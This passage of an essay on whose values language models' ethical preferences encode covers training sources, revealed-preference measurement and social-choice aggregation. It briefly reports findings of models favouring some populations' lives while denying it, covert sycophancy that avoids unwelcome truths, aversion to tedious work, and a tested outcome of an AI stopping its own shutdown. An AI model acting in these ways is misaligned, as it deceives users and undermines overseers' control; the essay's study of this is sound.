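# Whose Values Language Models' Ethical Preferences Encode, and How Social Choice Theory Would Aggregate Them

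## Background: model preferences, three candidate sources and the idea of aggregation

Large language models are AI systems that generate text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these models moral questions, and the models usually answer. A model's *ethical preference* is its tendency to choose one morally loaded option over another. The term implies nothing about feelings or consciousness. Machine learning researchers study where these preferences come from and whose preferences they resemble. Social choice theorists study how to combine many preferences into one decision, which matters when one model has to serve many people or when several models vote on the same question.

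In the footbridge dilemma, a standard test, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a footbridge into its path. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) put the case to five models in spring 2026. Gemini 3 Flash approved of the push on the ground that saving five lives produces more well-being than saving one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 rejected it, all on the ground that it would use a person as a means. In the milder "switch" case, where a lever sends the trolley onto a side track and kills one worker, all five models approved of pulling the lever.

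Gemini 3 Flash's yes might reflect the views of Google, which built it, the many essays on the trolley problem in its training text, or the views of the public. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 people's answers to the same family of dilemmas. On average across countries, 81 percent would sacrifice the one worker in the switch case and 51 percent would push the stranger, so about half of the respondents agree with the yes and about half with the no. In an intermediate case, where the side track loops back and the one worker's body stops the trolley, 72 percent of people would act, and three of Madur's five models approved. The models' approval therefore ranks the three cases in the same order as people's does. The resemblance is real, but it rests on five models and on volunteers, about a third of them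 young, college-educated men, and it doesn't show how the models came by their answers.

### Where people enter a model

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the developer gathers a very large body of text (web pages, books, forum threads, computer code) and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. The views of the people who wrote this text influence the model, because predicting an argument about euthanasia means predicting what people who write about euthanasia tend to conclude. Most of them wrote for other readers and never expected a model to learn from their text. Company staff also influence the model at this stage, since they decide which text to keep.

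Everything after pretraining is *post-training*. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate chosen answers to sample requests. Contractors and employees write these answers, though other models draft many of them. Far fewer people write these answers than wrote the pretraining text, so each has much more influence on the model. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a donor kidney, and found that fine-tuning on a small set of human decisions often brought the models' choices much closer to people's.

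*Preference optimisation* draws on annotators. An annotator reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score, r, so that differences in score reproduce the annotators' choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the usual formula:

P(an annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

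Equal scores mean an even split. A lead of one point means that 73 percent of annotators prefer A, and a lead of two points means 88 percent. The developer next shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its earlier state. In the ideal case the outcome is:

new probability of an answer ∝ earlier probability × e^(β × r)

Here the developer chooses β, which sets how strongly training favors answers that the reward model scores higher. Suppose that a model after SFT approves of the footbridge push 20 times in 100, and that the reward model scores approval one point above refusal. The model will then approve about 40 times in 100 with β at 1, and about 83 times with β at 3. With β at 1, the earlier text and example answers still keep the model from approving more than half the time, but with β at 3 the annotators' judgment has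 largely displaced them.

The last group is the company staff who write the rules. Several companies have a "constitution" or "model specification", a document that describes how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes how such principles shape the training signal directly. A model can take the place of a human annotator and compare answers against the written principles, in which case a few sentences by company staff replace thousands of individual judgments.

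### Preference, utility and social choice

A model *prefers* refusing over pushing if it would choose to refuse when it has both options. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from such choices, rather than one the model states when asked about its values. A preference inferred from a single wording of a question may reflect the wording instead of the model's preference. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini almost never approved of the footbridge push under three wordings of the question, but approved 92 percent of the time under a fourth, more neutral one.

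An *ethical utility* assigns a number to each morally loaded option so that always picking the option with the higher number would reproduce the model's choices, exactly or approximately. In an *ordinal* utility, only the order of the numbers matters. If a model prefers lying to stealing and stealing to killing, the numbers 100, 2 and 1 describe its preferences as well as 3, 2 and 1 do.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) give two conditions that a model's judgments must meet for numbers to represent them. The judgments must be complete, meaning that the model can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if x is at least as wrong as y, and y at least as wrong as z, then x is at least as wrong as z. They illustrate a failure of transitivity with three military targets. Striking the first forces civilians to watch soldiers die,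 striking the second damages an ally's tanks, and striking the third destroys a religious site. If a model judges striking the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first, no numbers can represent its judgments, because the first target's number would have to be larger than itself.

In a *cardinal* utility, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter. Reward scores are cardinal in this sense, because a gap of two points predicts a more lopsided split among annotators than a gap of one. The zero point is still arbitrary, since adding ten to every score changes no prediction. A score of 2 from one model therefore can't be compared directly with a score of 2 from another, which is a problem when adding scores from different models.

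List's *Social Choice Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the field as the study of collective decision procedures, which turn individual inputs (votes, preferences, judgments) into collective outputs. For instance, a majority vote among Madur's five models rejects the footbridge push by four to one. The field began in the 18th century with Condorcet and Borda, and List dates its modern growth to the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. Majority voting needs only ordinal preferences, while a rule that sums utilities needs cardinal ones and some reason to think that the voters' scales match.

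### What "represents" can mean

Whether a model's ethical utility represents the public depends on what "represents" means. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin examined the ordinary uses of "representation" and found a different view of the concept in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists four of these views. Descriptive representation is likeness between the representative and the represented. Formalistic representation concerns the institutional arrangements that authorise representatives and hold them accountable. Substantive representation is acting in people's interests, and symbolic representation is what the representative means to them.

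Two of Pitkin's ideas carry over to language models. A model represents a group *by resemblance* if its values are similar to the group's, and *by authorisation* if the group consented to giving it those values. A third sense, which is not on Pitkin's list, is also needed for models. A model represents a group *by origin* if it got its values from that group. Origin matters because all of a model's opinions derive from material that other people wrote or judged, and much of what researchers want to know is who those people were. Voters, by contrast, seldom care where a member of parliament picked up an opinion.

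One of these senses can easily hold without the others. Suppose an employee of an AI company, consulting nobody, writes a rule against using one person as a means to save others, and a model trained on the rule rejects the footbridge push. Suppose also that 70 percent of the people in some country reject it. The model resembles that public, but its preference did not originate there and nobody in the country authorised it. Some of the model's values may have come from the people who wrote the pretraining text, yet post-training may have moved the model away from their views, and most of them never gave permission for anything. Authorisation can also occur alone. Citizens might vote that models should decline life-and-death questions, although nearly all of them would answer such a question themselves.

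A survey that compares a model's answers with the public's can therefore establish resemblance and nothing more.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel is usually cited for distinguishing the technical problem of how to get values into a system from the normative problem of whose values they should be. Solving the first does not settle the second. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, cite Gabriel for the point that the right target remains open on both counts because people's values diverge. They distinguish social-choice approaches, which combine stakeholders' preferences into an ordering for the system to follow, from fair-process approaches, which derive principles that the system must apply. They place later work by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling in the second group. The choice between these approaches affects which sense of representation matters most.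 A model can depart from average opinion without wronging anyone if a fair process is what makes its values legitimate, but the same departure is a defect if legitimacy comes from matching people's preferences.

### The candidates

A model's *developer* is the first candidate source of its ethical utility. Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a trade-off between two values and gave them to twelve models. Priorities differed by company. Claude models put ethical responsibility first, Gemini 2.5 Pro stressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok leaned towards efficiency. Yet OpenAI's five models disagreed strongly with each other on some 26,000 of the requests even though they share one specification, so a company's rules evidently leave a good deal undecided.

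The people who wrote the *training data* could explain what models from different companies have in common. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) tested 39 models, found a shared core in the moral choices of the most consistent ones, and suggested that it may reflect regularities in the text they learned from. That text does not represent humanity evenly. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that training mainly on English can tilt a model towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

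Most people would probably like the *public* to be the source of models' preferences. Larger models come close to average human choices in dilemmas about self-driving cars, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models exaggerate these preferences, giving near-certain answers where people are split. "The public" is also vague. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on making AI behaviour socially desirable and found that many never properly say whose judgments should count.

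Some preferences may match none of the three sources. The kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues includes pairs of patients who differ only in how many family members depend on them. Most people favour the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. It is hard to think of a company that would want this or a body of writing that argues for it, though the study did not look for a cause and one may yet turn up. The models' answers were also far more uniform than people's, with minority answers making up 17 percent of the human responses and no more than about 6 percent of any model's. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may not share the preference about dependents, but training could still produce regularities that nobody holds as a value.

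### Aggregation happens twice

The people whose judgments shape a model disagree, and training has to combine their views into one set of dispositions. This is the first level of aggregation. It is easiest to see in the reward model, which behaves much like a voting rule because it gives each answer a single score however divided the annotators were. Halpern and colleagues point out that written principles also require aggregation, because writing a constitution means combining people's views about which principles to adopt.

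At the second level, the voters are models. Zhang and colleagues used a majority vote of Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether thousands of answers complied with OpenAI's specification. Any two judges agreed on between 68 and 77 percent of the answers, so the vote often had to settle disagreements.

Aggregating annotators' judgments within each model and then aggregating the models' votes can produce results that neither step would produce alone. For example, five models might each be trained on the judgments of five annotators and adopt their majority view. (Halpern and colleagues note that many developers do reduce split judgments to the majority label before training.) If three of the five annotators favour option A in three of the groups, and nobody favours it in the other two, A wins by three models to two with the support of only 9 of the 25 annotators. Electoral systems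 with districts have the same weakness, but voters can look up the totals. Someone who sees only the five models' votes can't tell that most of the annotators were against A.

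## How an ethical utility is inferred from a model's choices

Researchers have to measure a model's ethical utility before they can trace it to a source or count it as a vote. Asking the model for its opinion reveals little. If it rates "it is acceptable to lie to spare someone's feelings" at 4 out of 5, the rating doesn't show how far the model would move from its preferred answer on honesty to keep its preferred answer on privacy. Economists have the same difficulty with shoppers. One basket reveals little about a person's preferences, but several baskets bought at different prices show how much tea the person will give up for coffee. The economist Avner Seror applied this method to moral questions.

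### Moral questions with prices

In October 2024 Seror gave 39 models five statements to rate from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements call it morally acceptable:

- to withhold the truth if this prevents emotional harm
- to let machines make morally significant decisions alone if they are more efficient
- to use personal data without consent for significant benefits to society
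- to accept some risk of harm to a few people in order to save many lives
- to restrict individual autonomy if this improves overall welfare

Each model went through 161 rounds. In the first, it could answer freely. In the other 160, each of the five answers was multiplied by a price, and the results had to add up to 12. The price was 2 for one statement and 1 for the other four. If honesty had the price of 2, the answers (3, 2, 2, 1, 1) would give 6 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12, and raising the honesty answer by one point would require lowering the others by a total of two.

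Language models of that time often got such sums wrong, so Seror did the arithmetic for them. Each prompt listed 100 randomly drawn combinations that met the budget, and the model had to give the number of the one that best fitted its preferences. At these prices, 521 combinations cost exactly 12, so the model's favourite was missing from about four in five prompts.

Shoppers usually want more of everything, but a survey respondent may want to give a low answer. Seror therefore measured answers as distances from different corners of the scale. When all five answers start at 0, the model spends its budget on agreement. When all five start at 5, it spends its budget on disagreement, so an answer of 3 counts as two points. Each of the five statements can start at 0 or 5, which gives 32 corners, and using five sets of prices at each corner gives 160 rounds. Whenever a model's unconstrained answer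 from the first round was already within budget from some corner, Seror switched to the opposite corner so that the model would have a reason to spend its whole budget.

Some models refused to choose, and Seror left a round blank after three failed attempts. One Mistral model picked an option but added that the pick was random because it had no personal preferences. Several models chose "Option 1" in round after round.

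### GARP and Afriat's theorem

A model *reveals a preference* for one set of answers over another when it picks the first and the second would have cost no more. If the second would have cost less, the preference is strict. The test for consistency is the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines GARP as the requirement that there be no chain of choices in which each is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

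A model's choices can contradict each other with only two statements and a budget of 12. Suppose that at prices (2, 1) it picks the answers (5, 2), which cost 2×5 + 1×2 = 12, when (2, 5) would have cost only 9. At prices (1, 2) it picks (2, 5), which now costs 12, when (5, 2) would have cost 9. Each pick is then strictly revealed preferred to the other.

Economists care about this axiom in particular because of Afriat's theorem, which Sydney Afriat published in 1967. A finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function that all the choices maximise. (Concave means, roughly, that further points add less and less.) Choices that violate GARP can't have such a function, because utility could never rise along the forbidden chain but would have to be higher at the end than at the start. The more surprising half of the theorem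 is that GARP is the only requirement, so a utility function always exists for choices that satisfy it, at least mathematically.

The proof works by looking for two numbers for each choice t: a utility level u(t), and a positive number λ(t) that gives the worth of one more unit of budget. For every pair of choices s and t they must satisfy

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of s at t's prices − cost of t at t's prices)

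In the example, this gives u(2) ≤ u(1) − 3λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − 3λ(2). Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3(λ(1) + λ(2)), which is impossible when both λs are positive. When suitable numbers do exist, we can construct a utility function directly from them, though many other functions usually fit the choices equally well. The utility function must be "strictly increasing" because otherwise a function that gives every option the same utility would fit any choices.

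One slip in 160 rounds is enough to fail GARP, so researchers also measure how badly a chooser fails. The usual measure is the *critical cost efficiency index*. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes it as a discount on the budget: a pick counts as preferred to another option only if the other would have cost at most e times as much as the pick. The index is the largest e at which the violations vanish. In the example, setting e to 0.75 shrinks the budget from 12 to 9, at which point neither pick beats a strictly cheaper rival and the contradiction is gone. At any higher e it comes back, so the index is 0.75. A perfectly consistent chooser scores 1. (Seror's printed definition is inverted and gives one minus this number, but the scores in the paper follow the usual convention.)

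Andrews points out that the index can miss violations that involve exact ties. Suppose the model picks (5, 2) at the first prices and (4, 4) at the second. This breaks GARP, since (4, 4) also costs 12 at the first prices and (5, 2) costs only 9 at the second. But the slightest discount removes the tie, so the index is 1. Andrews's remedy is to draw prices at random from a continuous range, where exact ties practically never happen. Seror's prices are the whole numbers 1 and 2, so ties should be common.

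Whole numbers cause a bigger problem in the other direction. Dziewulski and colleagues note that someone who maximises utility perfectly can still violate GARP when goods come only in whole units, and this can happen in the example above. If the menu contains only whole-number answers that use the budget of 12 exactly, as Seror's menus do, the first round offers just (5, 2) and (4, 4), and the second just (2, 5) and (4, 4). A model whose utility is the same for (5, 2) and (2, 5), and lower for (4, 4), would make exactly the picks that violate GARP. Picking (5, 2) in the first round wouldn't mean rejecting (2, 5), because (2, 5) wasn't on the menu. With five statements the menus have many more options, but each shows only 100 of 521 combinations, so even a model with perfectly stable moral preferences would probably score below 1.

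### What Seror found

Because the menus themselves lower scores, Seror compared each model with 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same menus. A model passes at the 5% level if no more than 5% of the random choosers score at least as high.

Two models passed at the 1% level, an experimental Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet. Seven passed at 5%: those two, a preview version of GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen1.5 110B and Mixtral 8x22B. Nine passed at 10%. If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have passed at 5%. Seven is clearly more than that, so some of these models were choosing systematically, but one or two of the seven may have passed by chance.

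The seven models' indices are low, from 0.333 to 0.417. Their choices look consistent only if one ignores every comparison except those in which the rejected answers cost less than about half as much as the chosen ones. Andrews cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and averaged above 0.997, better than people do in comparable experiments. In Seror's study, three versions of GPT-3.5 scored between 0.267 and 0.294. It seems unlikely that the same family of models is almost perfectly consistent about food and risk but very inconsistent about morals. The earlier experiment used two goods instead of five and far fewer budgets, which could explain much of the gap.

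Size didn't help either. Llama 3.2 1B passed, while Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o did not. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 1B have the same index, 0.333, but their results differ because each model is compared with random choosers facing that model's own menus and rounds, and Llama 3.2 1B answered only 149 of the 160.

For the seven models that passed at 5%, Seror also estimated a utility function with a single peak:

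u(q) = −½ × Σ a(s) × (q(s) − b(s))²

Here q(s) is the answer to statement s, b(s) is the model's ideal answer and a(s) is the weight it puts on that statement. The ideal answers together make up the model's *ideal point*. If all five weights are equal, missing the ideal by two points on one statement is as bad as missing it by one point on four statements. The estimated weights were fairly equal, and every ideal answer fell between 2.2 and 3.06, near the middle of the scale. GPT-4 differed slightly from the other models, with ideal answers of about 3.05 on withholding the truth and on risking harm to a few. Seror interprets this as a hint of a more utilitarian outlook.

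Estimated ideal answers near 2.5 may reflect moderate moral views or mostly noise. The 32 corners lie symmetrically around the middle of the scale, so a model that picked at random would also tend to have estimates near 2.5. Llama 3.2 1B answered 0 to all five statements when it could answer freely, but its estimated ideal answers are all between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests that the free answers may be a kind of self-censorship and that the constrained choices bring out a more neutral position. It is at least as likely that this very small model was reacting to the numbers on the menu and had no position to censor. Seror treats these estimates as secondary, since none of the models satisfies GARP outright. The same doubt would apply to the results of any voting rule that places models by their ideal points.

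Even a clear pass would not show that a model has ethical preferences, because GARP is applied only to the numbers. A model that ignored the statements and always took the option whose five numbers were closest to 3 would be maximising a utility function, and might well beat the random choosers, without any preference about honesty or privacy. Running the same menus with five meaningless statements, or with the statements reversed ("it is wrong to withhold the truth..."), would distinguish such a model from one that responds to the statements. Seror used one wording throughout and names sensitivity to small changes in the prompt as a limit of the study. Andrews adds that a model can have coherent preferences for anything, so it could pass every such test while pursuing terrible aims.

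The efficiency index may also be unsuitable for this kind of survey. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (Seror, 2024), revised in July 2026, develops the theory of priced surveys and replaces the index with the largest share of rounds that a single ideal point can explain. The index's discount shrinks every budget towards one fixed origin and assumes that more is better. Neither assumption suits a respondent who has an ideal answer somewhere in the middle and faces budgets from different corners. In a test with 469 French respondents, two policy questions and 19 priced rounds, the average share was 82 percent. This result can't be compared with the models' scores, because the respondents moved sliders along the whole budget line and had only two questions to balance. The published scores for the 39 models still use the older index.

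### The similarity network

To find out whether the seven passing models shared a morality, Seror pooled their choices. Seror drew 20 rounds from each model, never the same round twice, and searched for the largest group of models whose combined choices could have come from a single chooser at an efficiency of 0.333. That group became the first "type", and Seror repeated the search among the remaining models until every model had a type. Seror did this for 500 synthetic datasets and recorded how often each pair of models was assigned to the same type.

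Pairs of models shared a type in 24 to 48 percent of the datasets. The share was highest, at 48 percent, for each pair among Claude 3 Sonnet, the experimental Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen1.5 110B. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest shares, at most 31 percent with any other model. Seror reports a shared moral core based on these figures.

These results are weak evidence for that claim. Two models can share a type while giving quite different answers, as Seror says, because the procedure tests only whether one utility function could have produced both sets of choices. At an efficiency of 0.333, that test is easy to pass. The earlier test used random choosers as a benchmark, but the network has none. If two random choosers were also grouped together in a third of the datasets, then 24 to 48 percent would mean very little.

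All 39 models are also several generations old, so the study is better read as a demonstration of a method than as a description of current models.

### Comparing outcomes two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a much simpler task. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a ceramic coffee mug" to the AI stopping an attempt to shut it down, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, with "A" or "B" as the only allowed replies. Each pair came up 20 times, ten times in each order, which gives a probability of choosing one outcome over the other. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, a sampling procedure picked out roughly 9,000 informative ones.

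They then fitted a *Thurstonian* utility, in which the utility of an outcome isn't a fixed number but varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model picks whichever outcome happens to have the higher utility at that moment:

P(the model prefers x to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ turns its argument into a probability between 0 and 1, with Φ(0) = 0.5. If x's mean is one point above y's and both standard deviations are 1, the model picks x 76 percent of the time. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the same gap raises this to 92 percent. The formula closely resembles the one for reward models, but each outcome has its own amount of noise. It also allows for inconsistent choices, which would count as violations under GARP.

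A utility fitted in this way can be tested on pairs held out from the fitting. GPT-4o's utility predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0 percent of these pairs, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated model that answered "A" or "B" at random. Accuracy rose with general capability, correlating at about 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Circular preferences also became rarer, making up less than 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest models.

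GPT-4o looks coherent here but no better than random in Seror's study. Differences between the setups explain most of this discrepancy, so I would not call it a contradiction.

Choosing between a coffee mug and $5,000 is easy, and most people would agree on the answer, but picking the best of 100 rows of five numbers is hard for anyone. Averaging over both orders of the options also removes much inconsistency before the utility is fitted. A model that always answers "A" reverses its choice each time the order changes, but it looks indifferent in the averaged data. Fitting a single utility can likewise obscure the fact that a model switches between several preference orderings.

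Some of the choices were clearly moral. Mazeika and colleagues calculated how many lives in one country a model would trade for lives in another, and found that models favoured some populations, although the same models answer that they do not rank lives when asked directly. The method can therefore detect ethical preferences that direct questions would miss.

The fitted utilities of different companies' models also became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining text is the cause, but they didn't test this, and similar post-training could have the same effect. They did show that a model's utility is easy to change. They simulated a citizens' assembly, with language models playing citizens whose profiles came from US census data, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the assembly's preferences. The model's agreement with the assembly's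 majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. No actual citizens took part, so the model came to resemble simulated people more closely without any real people authorising its preferences.

Whether the size of the gap between two utilities can be trusted is a separate question. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) examined the scores from which a model computes the probability of its next word. When the model has to answer with a single letter, the rule that turns scores into probabilities has the same form as a standard economic model of noisy choice, so researchers with access to the model's internals can read its utilities directly from the scores. Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models hypothetical investment portfolios. The models ranked the portfolios consistently, with almost no circular preferences. But moving a portfolio from first to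 second place on the menu could change its score, and adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than both others could change how strongly a model preferred one of the two. The study concerns financial risk, and moral choices may behave differently. If they behave the same way, a model's ranking of moral options is more trustworthy than the distances between them, which is a problem for any rule that adds utilities.

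### Choices that a model has to carry out

When a model says it would rather have the coffee mug, its answer has no consequences for it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that such answers are still stated preferences, and they reserve "revealed" for choices with consequences. Their definition is narrower than the usual one, but the distinction is real. They had each of 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one it had chosen.

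| Study | Models | Options | Does the model carry out its choice? | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seror | 39 | Sets of answers to five moral statements | No | Ethics |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 | Two described outcomes | No | Mixed, including ethics and politics |
| Buchanan and Foster | 12 | Investment portfolios | No | Financial risk |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 | Two tasks or questions | Yes | Work, not ethics |

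In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as sorting 20 words or 40. They chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious (sorting, converting temperatures) than when it was creative (inventing metaphors), even when the jobs were equally long, and the difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, they chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, and the rest were "leisure" questions, which the researchers wrote by working backwards from what models produce when they are free to write anything. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions. A third experiment used tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of real occupational work, and the models preferred technical and scientific tasks to real estate tasks.

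Wang and colleagues report preferences as Elo scores, the scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not want to hear scored 310 points lower than otherwise similar ones, which means odds of about six to one against their being chosen. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids telling an unwelcome truth by choosing a different question. Requests for ethical judgments also scored strongly negative for all 20 models. These scores don't show which moral view a model favours, but they suggest that surveys like Seror's give models a kind of task they prefer to avoid.

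As in the study by Mazeika and colleagues, more capable models had fewer circular preferences. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and circularity was −0.67. The trend was weaker on the professional tasks. Without the models that strongly favour whichever option comes first (or second), the correlation on those tasks was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

The paper's most ambitious claim is that many of these preferences are *emergent*, meaning that training objectives don't explain them. Companies sell models largely to do tedious work, so they have good reason to train against an aversion to it. Post-training rewards useful answers, yet the models prefer abstract musing to helping someone fix a computer. As far as the researchers can tell, nobody has a reason to make a model dislike real estate. If they are right, some of a model's preferences reflect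 neither what its developer intended nor what the public wants.

By this argument, developers probably didn't intend these preferences, but training may still have caused them. Annotators may have rewarded lively answers over dull ones without anyone planning it, and Wang and colleagues trace covert sycophancy to training on human feedback, which taught earlier models to flatter. Some of the preferences may also be side effects of how the questions were written. Language models helped write the leisure questions, the Quora users wrote the others, and the same study finds that models prefer well-written prompts. The aversion to tedium may also come from pretraining text, since many people have written about hating boring work. Wang and colleagues couldn't check whether it was there before post-training because they had no access to the models at that stage.

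## Whether a model has one ethical ordering, several or none

Fitting a utility function to a model's choices always yields a ranking, even if the model has no stable ranking. If a model ranks the same wrongs differently at different times, it has no single set of values to trace to a developer, a body of text or the public. Researchers would have to trace each ranking separately, or trace individual answers instead.

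Most evaluations of language models' moral competence don't test whether the models' judgments are consistent. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers on the subject in *Beyond Verdicts*. Researchers compared the models' judgments with a reference answer, such as an expert's or a crowd's, in 52 of the papers, but checked the judgments for consistency in only 28.

### Testing for a single ordering

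In a Thurstonian utility, random noise makes choices vary while the ordering behind them stays fixed. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether such noise can explain models' inconsistencies. They used characters from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should hit. Each of the 50 characters was a type of pedestrian, such as a male executive or a pregnant woman, combined with the state of the crossing signal. Seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) repeatedly had to choose which character to sacrifice in each of the 1,225 possible pairs, with four wordings of the instructions and both orders of the characters.

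The test relies on *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then

P(A over C) ≥ max( P(A over B), P(B over C) )

If a chooser has one score per option and adds the same kind of random noise to every score, its choices follow a rule. When it picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. Real data sometimes break this rule by chance, so the researchers simulated 1,000 datasets from a single noisy ordering and compared how far the simulated and real data fell short of it.

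All seven models fell short by more than chance would explain, even within a single wording and order. On the Moral Machine pairs, the typical shortfall beyond chance ranged from about 3 to 9 percentage points. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and a male executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

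Chawla and colleagues conclude too strongly that no single utility, however noisy, can explain the choices. The rule holds only if every option is equally noisy, and the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted don't assume that. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.1 for A and B and 3 for C. A then beats B more than 99 percent of the time but beats C only 63 percent of the time, so the rule fails even though the means stay in the same order. Circular majorities like GPT-OSS 20B's are better evidence against a single utility, because utilities of the kind Mazeika and colleagues fitted can't produce them at any noise levels. The average shortfalls combine these circles with milder violations.

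### Several orderings inside one model

A model might instead switch between several consistent orderings. Suppose it ranks three characters in the order x, y, z a third of the time, y, z, x another third, and z, x, y the rest. It will then pick x over y, y over z and z over x, each two times in three, which is the same cycle that separate voters can produce by majority vote.

Chawla and colleagues express this idea as a *mixture Bradley–Terry* model:

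P(i over j) = Σ π(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + e^(−(θ(i,k) − θ(j,k)))) ]

The sum runs over the orderings k. The language model uses ordering k with probability π(k), and θ(i,k) is option i's score in that ordering. The term α(k) is the chance of a coin flip, which the researchers added because models sometimes write that they are picking at random. With one ordering and no coin flips, the formula is the same as for reward models.

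The effective number of orderings is e^(−Σ π(k) log π(k)), where π(k) is the weight on ordering k. It equals 1 if one ordering has all the weight, and it rises as the weight spreads. People's choices in the Moral Machine data split into three orderings with weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent, so the effective number is about 2.6.

| Chooser | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Atomic half-lives |
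|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well.)

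The most common human ordering protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. A minority ordering, with 26 percent of the weight, protects doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the most common human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68, and doesn't reflect the minority ordering. Gemma 3 12B doesn't match either human ordering. Google built both models, but their overall rankings are almost uncorrelated (0.06).

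The human figure of 2.57 comes from many people's pooled votes, so it mostly reflects disagreement between people, while a model's figure reflects variation within one model. Someone who always protects children would score 1, so the human figure is not a standard of consistency for models.

The models' figures are also hard to interpret. The researchers allowed at most five orderings, so DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is close to the maximum, and in trials on simulated data their method worked less well with five orderings than with fewer. Gemma 4 31B scores 1.00 on the Moral Machine but still fails the test for a single ordering there, by a wider margin than GPT-OSS 20B, so its inconsistencies must come from something other than the orderings the method can find.

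The factual tasks give another reason to doubt that several orderings mean several moralities. DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver as the third-largest city on the list in orderings with 41 percent of the weight, but 41st in its most common ordering. This difference doesn't reflect plural values, because city size is a matter of fact. Chawla and colleagues call it structured confusion and reserve "value pluralism" for the moral and aesthetic tasks, but the statistics look the same in both cases, so a model that is confused about whom to save would also appear to have several moralities.

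### Seven principles and sixty sets of choices

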